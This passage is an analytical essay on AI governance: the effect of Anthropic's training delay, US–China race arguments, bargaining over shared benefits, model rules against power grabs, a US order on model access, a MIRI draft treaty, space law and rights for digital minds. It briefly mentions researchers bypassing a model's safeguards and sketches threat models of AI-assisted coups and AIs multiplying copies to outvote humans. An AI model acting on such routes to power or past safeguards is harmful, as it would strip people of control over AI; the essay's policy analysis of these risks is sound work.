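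The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of a training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research.

Even on Bostrom's terms, a small reduction in risk would justify a delay this short. If cures also arrived two or three days later, 340,000 to 510,000 more people would die before the cures came, or about 1 in 20,000 of the people now alive. The delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if the extra work reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

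The six weeks matter most for security, which has to be working before there is a new model to steal. Governments and other companies gain only the two or three days. The delay therefore gives Anthropic time to prepare for its own model, but gives the world little more time to prepare for superintelligence.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the company gave up little by delaying, and the delay changed little. Evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to tell whether this happened, but the announcement alone isn't enough to know.

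Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable. He wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If developers did this for every improved model from January 2027, Lifland expects that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two months later than it otherwise would. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the forecasting model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays add up over several generations of models, but during each wait researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. None of these measures would provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

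In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

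### Whether China would pause

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made the same objection more bluntly on 8 September, nearly three months before Amodei's announcement. Axios quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter.

If Bessent is right, *q* in the two-period example is 100%, so waiting is worth −1 and deploying now is worth 8. But this assumes that China is both willing and able to deploy such a system in the next period. If China needs two periods, the developer can wait for one and still be first. The objection is therefore much stronger against a pause longer than the American lead than against a shorter one.

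Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a six-week delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks, it would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If the lead is only three months, as one recent comparison of public models suggests, the delay could use up nearly half. But Anthropic's closest competitors are American, and Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic waited alone, it would risk losing ground mostly to companies that the US government could also require to wait.

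Amodei's reply to the objection, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. This may justify delays of weeks or months, but Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause to start as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a joint slowdown. If China clearly meant to race whatever happened, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Bessent treats China's refusal as a fact, while Lifland wants to test whether China would refuse before giving up the chance to wait.

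In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked for that chance by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that society "may need the option to buy time" and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown. In the two-period example, tools that cut the chance of a reckless rival from 50% to 5% would raise the value of waiting from 4 to 8.5, making waiting better than deploying now.

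## Which decisions cannot be left until later

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wanted governments to develop the tools for a slowdown before anyone needed them. A sceptic could call this wasted effort, because a superintelligence would be better than people at designing such tools, and at nearly everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) raises this objection to its own argument. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence will take over and no other preparation will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems, so people should work on alignment now and leave everything else until later.

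MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that many problems can be left to superintelligence. If AI will soon be far better than people at finding new drugs, a chemist who searches by hand today makes a difference only until that AI arrives. They also see little value in preparing now for advanced nanotechnology, beyond training a few experts, because they expect it to come late. But waiting works only if the problem can still be solved when superintelligence arrives and whoever controls the superintelligence wants to solve it.

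### Openings that close early

A coup meets neither condition. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that people could use AI to seize power before AI could seize it alone, because an AI has an easier task with helpers in high office. The plotters would then control any later superintelligence, so nobody else could ask it to restore the old balance of power.

Other problems may arise late, but people must start working on their solutions early. A treaty can take years to negotiate, and faster AI would not necessarily speed up the people negotiating it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological progress squeezed into ten years, with all events sped up tenfold. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that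 even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier decision.

A one-year intelligence explosion could begin and end within a single presidential term, so voters might elect the president who oversees it before they know it is coming. AI researchers have influence now because they can refuse to work for a reckless company, but they will lose most of it once AI can do their jobs.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

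Some agreements are possible only while the outcome is uncertain. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this uncertainty a *veil of ignorance*. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise that, if it reaches superintelligence first, it will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits.

Suppose the winner of the race would control everything, and the country that is behind has a 20% chance of winning. Its rulers would probably value their first fifth of the world's resources more than their last. One way to express this is to set the value of a share equal to its square root, so that controlling everything is worth 1. For the follower, the two options are worth

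a guaranteed 20%: √0.20 ≈ 0.45

a 20% chance of everything: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

The leader also gains from agreeing to share before anyone has won, because a guaranteed 80% is worth about 0.89 and an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80. But once the leader has won, sharing would reduce the value of its outcome from 1 to about 0.89.

The reason to share fades before the race ends. On these assumptions, the smallest guaranteed share each side would accept is the square of its chance of winning, and they can bargain over whatever remains:

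| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the follower would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| 95% | 90.25% | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 2% |

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to secure a clear lead first and then offer China a share of the benefits. By then China would accept a smaller share, but the United States would have less reason to offer anything.

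The bargain can fail even at the start. If each side thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand a share of at least 64%, and no division could satisfy both. If rulers valued every extra share equally, a guaranteed 20% would be worth as much as a 20% chance of everything, so neither side would gain by agreeing. Rulers who mainly wanted to dominate their rival would refuse the bargain.

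The winner must also keep its promise. Suppose the follower intends to keep its own, and believes the leader would do the same with probability *k*. The follower should sign if

0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × *k* × 0.45 > 0.2

which means that *k* must be above about 31%. The leader needs to be about 47% confident in the follower. Neither needs complete trust, but even this much may be hard to get, because nobody could punish a country that controlled superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible promises would be very hard to make, and hope that AI could help to enforce them.

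Similar reasoning applies within a country. Nearly all Americans might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could gain that control through AI, those people will have more reason to oppose limits on their power.

### What AI refuses to do

AI companies largely decide for themselves what their models will refuse, in documents they call model specifications or constitutions. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, explains that these documents contain some absolute rules, such as never giving serious help to people who want weapons capable of mass casualties. They also rely on a general idea of good character, which is much harder to write into law.

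MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to settle the most dangerous cases in advance. For example, if an AI must obey both the American president and the constitution, someone has to decide how sure it must be that a presidential order is unconstitutional before it refuses. Soldiers and officials now provide some protection against a power grab because they can refuse to help, and a model that also refused could replace some of that protection.

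The law doesn't yet require AI agents to refuse illegal orders. LawAI supports designing them to refuse, but points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that the law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. Before requiring refusal, legislators would have to define which laws an agent could break.

A dispute in 2026 showed how strongly a government may resist such limits. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026) adds that the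 majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

The government's concern has a basis, because a company that can make an army's AI refuse orders has some power over the army. That power could let the company's head stage a coup. A rule against helping to seize power would therefore have to apply to the company's leaders as well as the president, and outsiders would need to check that the model followed it.

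A developer can still change a model's rules when it trains the next version. That will become much harder if AI replaces soldiers and officials, because the leaders who benefit from obedient AI may then decide whether its rules change. Developers should therefore give models a rule against power grabs before that happens, but they can keep revising their ideas of good character for years afterwards.

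### American control over new models

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order on access to advanced models. Under the order, the NSA decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must design a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government can also help choose those partners. Under one clause, nothing in the order authorises a compulsory licence.

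Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Before the order, researchers at Amazon had reportedly bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it do cybersecurity work that Anthropic had tried to block. A senior official told Politico anonymously that the government had first spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate. The models returned on 1 July.

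OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies can't treat a request as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, similarly describes power moving from the companies to the government.

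The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but did not publish it. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

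A later president could revoke the order with a signature, as Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on AI. The practices that develop around it may last longer. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), describes the classified tests and the review period as significant new mechanisms. Companies may plan their launches around official approval, and officials may get used to granting it. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and tries to bypass ordinary rulemaking, which usually gives the public a chance to object.

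Conner gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly treat one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other. His think tank often criticizes the administration, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. His argument is about who can check such a decision. The technical threshold for a covered model can wait, because the NSA can revise it as models improve. Published rules and a right of appeal are more urgent, because an official who has already used the power to help an ally will have a reason to oppose both.

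### Human control of weapons

Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that in September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

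Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Either country could abandon it without formally breaking anything, and "involved" could mean very little. An officer who had to approve 600 targets an hour would still be involved, but would have only six seconds for each.

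MacAskill and Moorhouse think early rules on autonomous weapons could affect whether countries build large drone armies later. A strict rule would cost a country much more once it had bought a million drones and dismissed the soldiers they replaced, so a written definition of human control is most useful before countries buy the drones. Negotiators can leave some details of inspection until later, though neither side is likely to trust a rule for long if it can't check that the other is complying.

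### A treaty or a slowdown

MIRI's researchers have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

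- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

The proposed limits would stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that could lead to superintelligence.

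Without the research ban, the limits would soon stop working. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would fall below 10²² in

ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and anyone could then train it without approval. At the faster rate MIRI estimated for recent models, that would take less than two years. The coalition could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

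Scher and colleagues give further reasons not to wait. Chips will spread to more places, and governments may build secret data centres. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors will have to control how people use chips to run models as well as to train them, which is more intrusive.

The treaty is still a draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will to adopt it. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Finding and counting chips is urgent because it gets harder every year, but governments have more time to agree on the exact limits and the conditions for lifting them.

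The halt could be hard to end, because the conditions for lifting it might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. If experts never agreed, the halt could last indefinitely. It would also give governments new powers to track chips and researchers, which they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence.

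The AI Futures Project prefers slowing AI development to stopping it for decades. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights".

*A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes a plan in which the United States and China declare their chips, pause training, and later resume under rules that open all frontier research to inspection. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its chips rather than let its rival capture them, so neither could race ahead with the computing power it had built up during the slowdown.

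The group doubts that a complete halt would last. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, fell apart after 30 years, and a race that resumed suddenly might be more dangerous than a careful advance. It would prefer a halt if the agreement were stable and more capable AI did little to help with safety. MIRI expects more capable systems to add danger faster than they add solutions. Much of the disagreement is therefore about alignment rather than diplomacy.

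Critics think the story avoids the hardest political questions. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes it for giving the two countries no procedure for making decisions together. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that a shared fear of disaster does not settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or how to divide the gains. The story assumes that the United States acts in the world's best interests while it is well ahead, but in the bargaining example, that is when it has the least reason to share.

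The plan also protects some choices better than others. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s, even though the plan's slowdown is meant to keep everything reversible. People could still destroy the data centres, but Kulveit and colleagues would expect them to have lost much of their influence over the government that decides whether to do so.

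### Space law

A country could make a temporary lead in AI permanent by using it to claim most of the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and kept much of that land through later upheavals.

A March 2025 paper predicted that governments would make major new agreements about space by around 2027. The last significant one had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, so a new one could still be in force during an intelligence explosion. Lawyers could later cite even a seemingly minor decision, such as who may mine an asteroid, as a precedent for much larger claims.

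People can decide later how to divide up the stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse want a rule that spacecraft may leave the solar system only with broad international consent, which would give people time to consult superintelligence first. They think governments might accept this easily because few of them care about the question yet. Limits on claiming resources within the solar system could be set to take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's, so that governments could agree on them before knowing which country they would restrain.

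### Digital minds

Some future AI systems may be conscious or matter morally for other reasons, and scientists might not agree on which ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such *digital minds* would have no legal protection by default. If they can suffer, waiting for certainty could allow a great deal of suffering that nobody could undo. Companies that depended on the unpaid work of digital minds would also have a reason to oppose protecting them later.

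Granting AIs rights too early could be just as hard to reverse. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gave each copy of an AI a vote. If a single AI doubled its copies every month, they would outnumber the human voters in 27 months and could then vote against any attempt to take the right away. Property rights are harder to judge, because they might make AIs less inclined to seize power by force by letting them pursue their goals legally, but could also speed up a gradual loss of human control.

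Voting rights for AIs can therefore wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider research the most urgent task, and suggest some basic design standards, such as requiring that conscious AIs be able to express their interests and refuse a task for good reasons. A developer can drop such a standard more easily than a government can take back the vote. A right to quit would need careful wording, since a company could restart the same mind from a saved copy.

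### Rules that outlast their reasons

Fear of missing a deadline can lead to a bad decision that lasts. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that a government may lock in poor rules by acting too early or lose the chance to act by waiting. They want governments to prepare to regulate before deciding what to regulate. For example, a government could require companies to report on their models, protect whistleblowers, train people to test AI, and write definitions that officials can update without a new law.

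They expect this to cost taxpayers money but put little burden on companies. The American experience in 2026 suggests another drawback. A government that learns to test models also gains influence over the companies that make them, and a later administration could use that influence in ways nobody intended. Because preparation keeps choices open for whoever is in office, it also needs legal limits.

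An expiry date is one such limit, and Trump's June order has none. With an expiry date, a rule lapses instead of staying in force when legislators can't agree. Suppose Congress passes only one in five of the bills it considers. A bad rule with no expiry date then has an 80% chance of surviving an attempt to repeal it. With an expiry date, it has an 80% chance of lapsing, but a good rule is just as likely to lapse.

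Expiry dates therefore work best for powers that officials will want to renew, such as a power to suspend a model, and badly for limits on officials, who could let a rule against AI-assisted coups run out. Who decides on renewal also matters. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it year after year because the president who holds the powers can extend them. Conner wants any power to restrict models to be temporary, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

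Legislators can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A rule tied to that marker would not restrict companies if the explosion never came. But the companies hold most of the data on how much of that work AI does, and a company close to the threshold would have a reason to undercount it. So the law would have to give outside inspectors access to company records well before the threshold was near.
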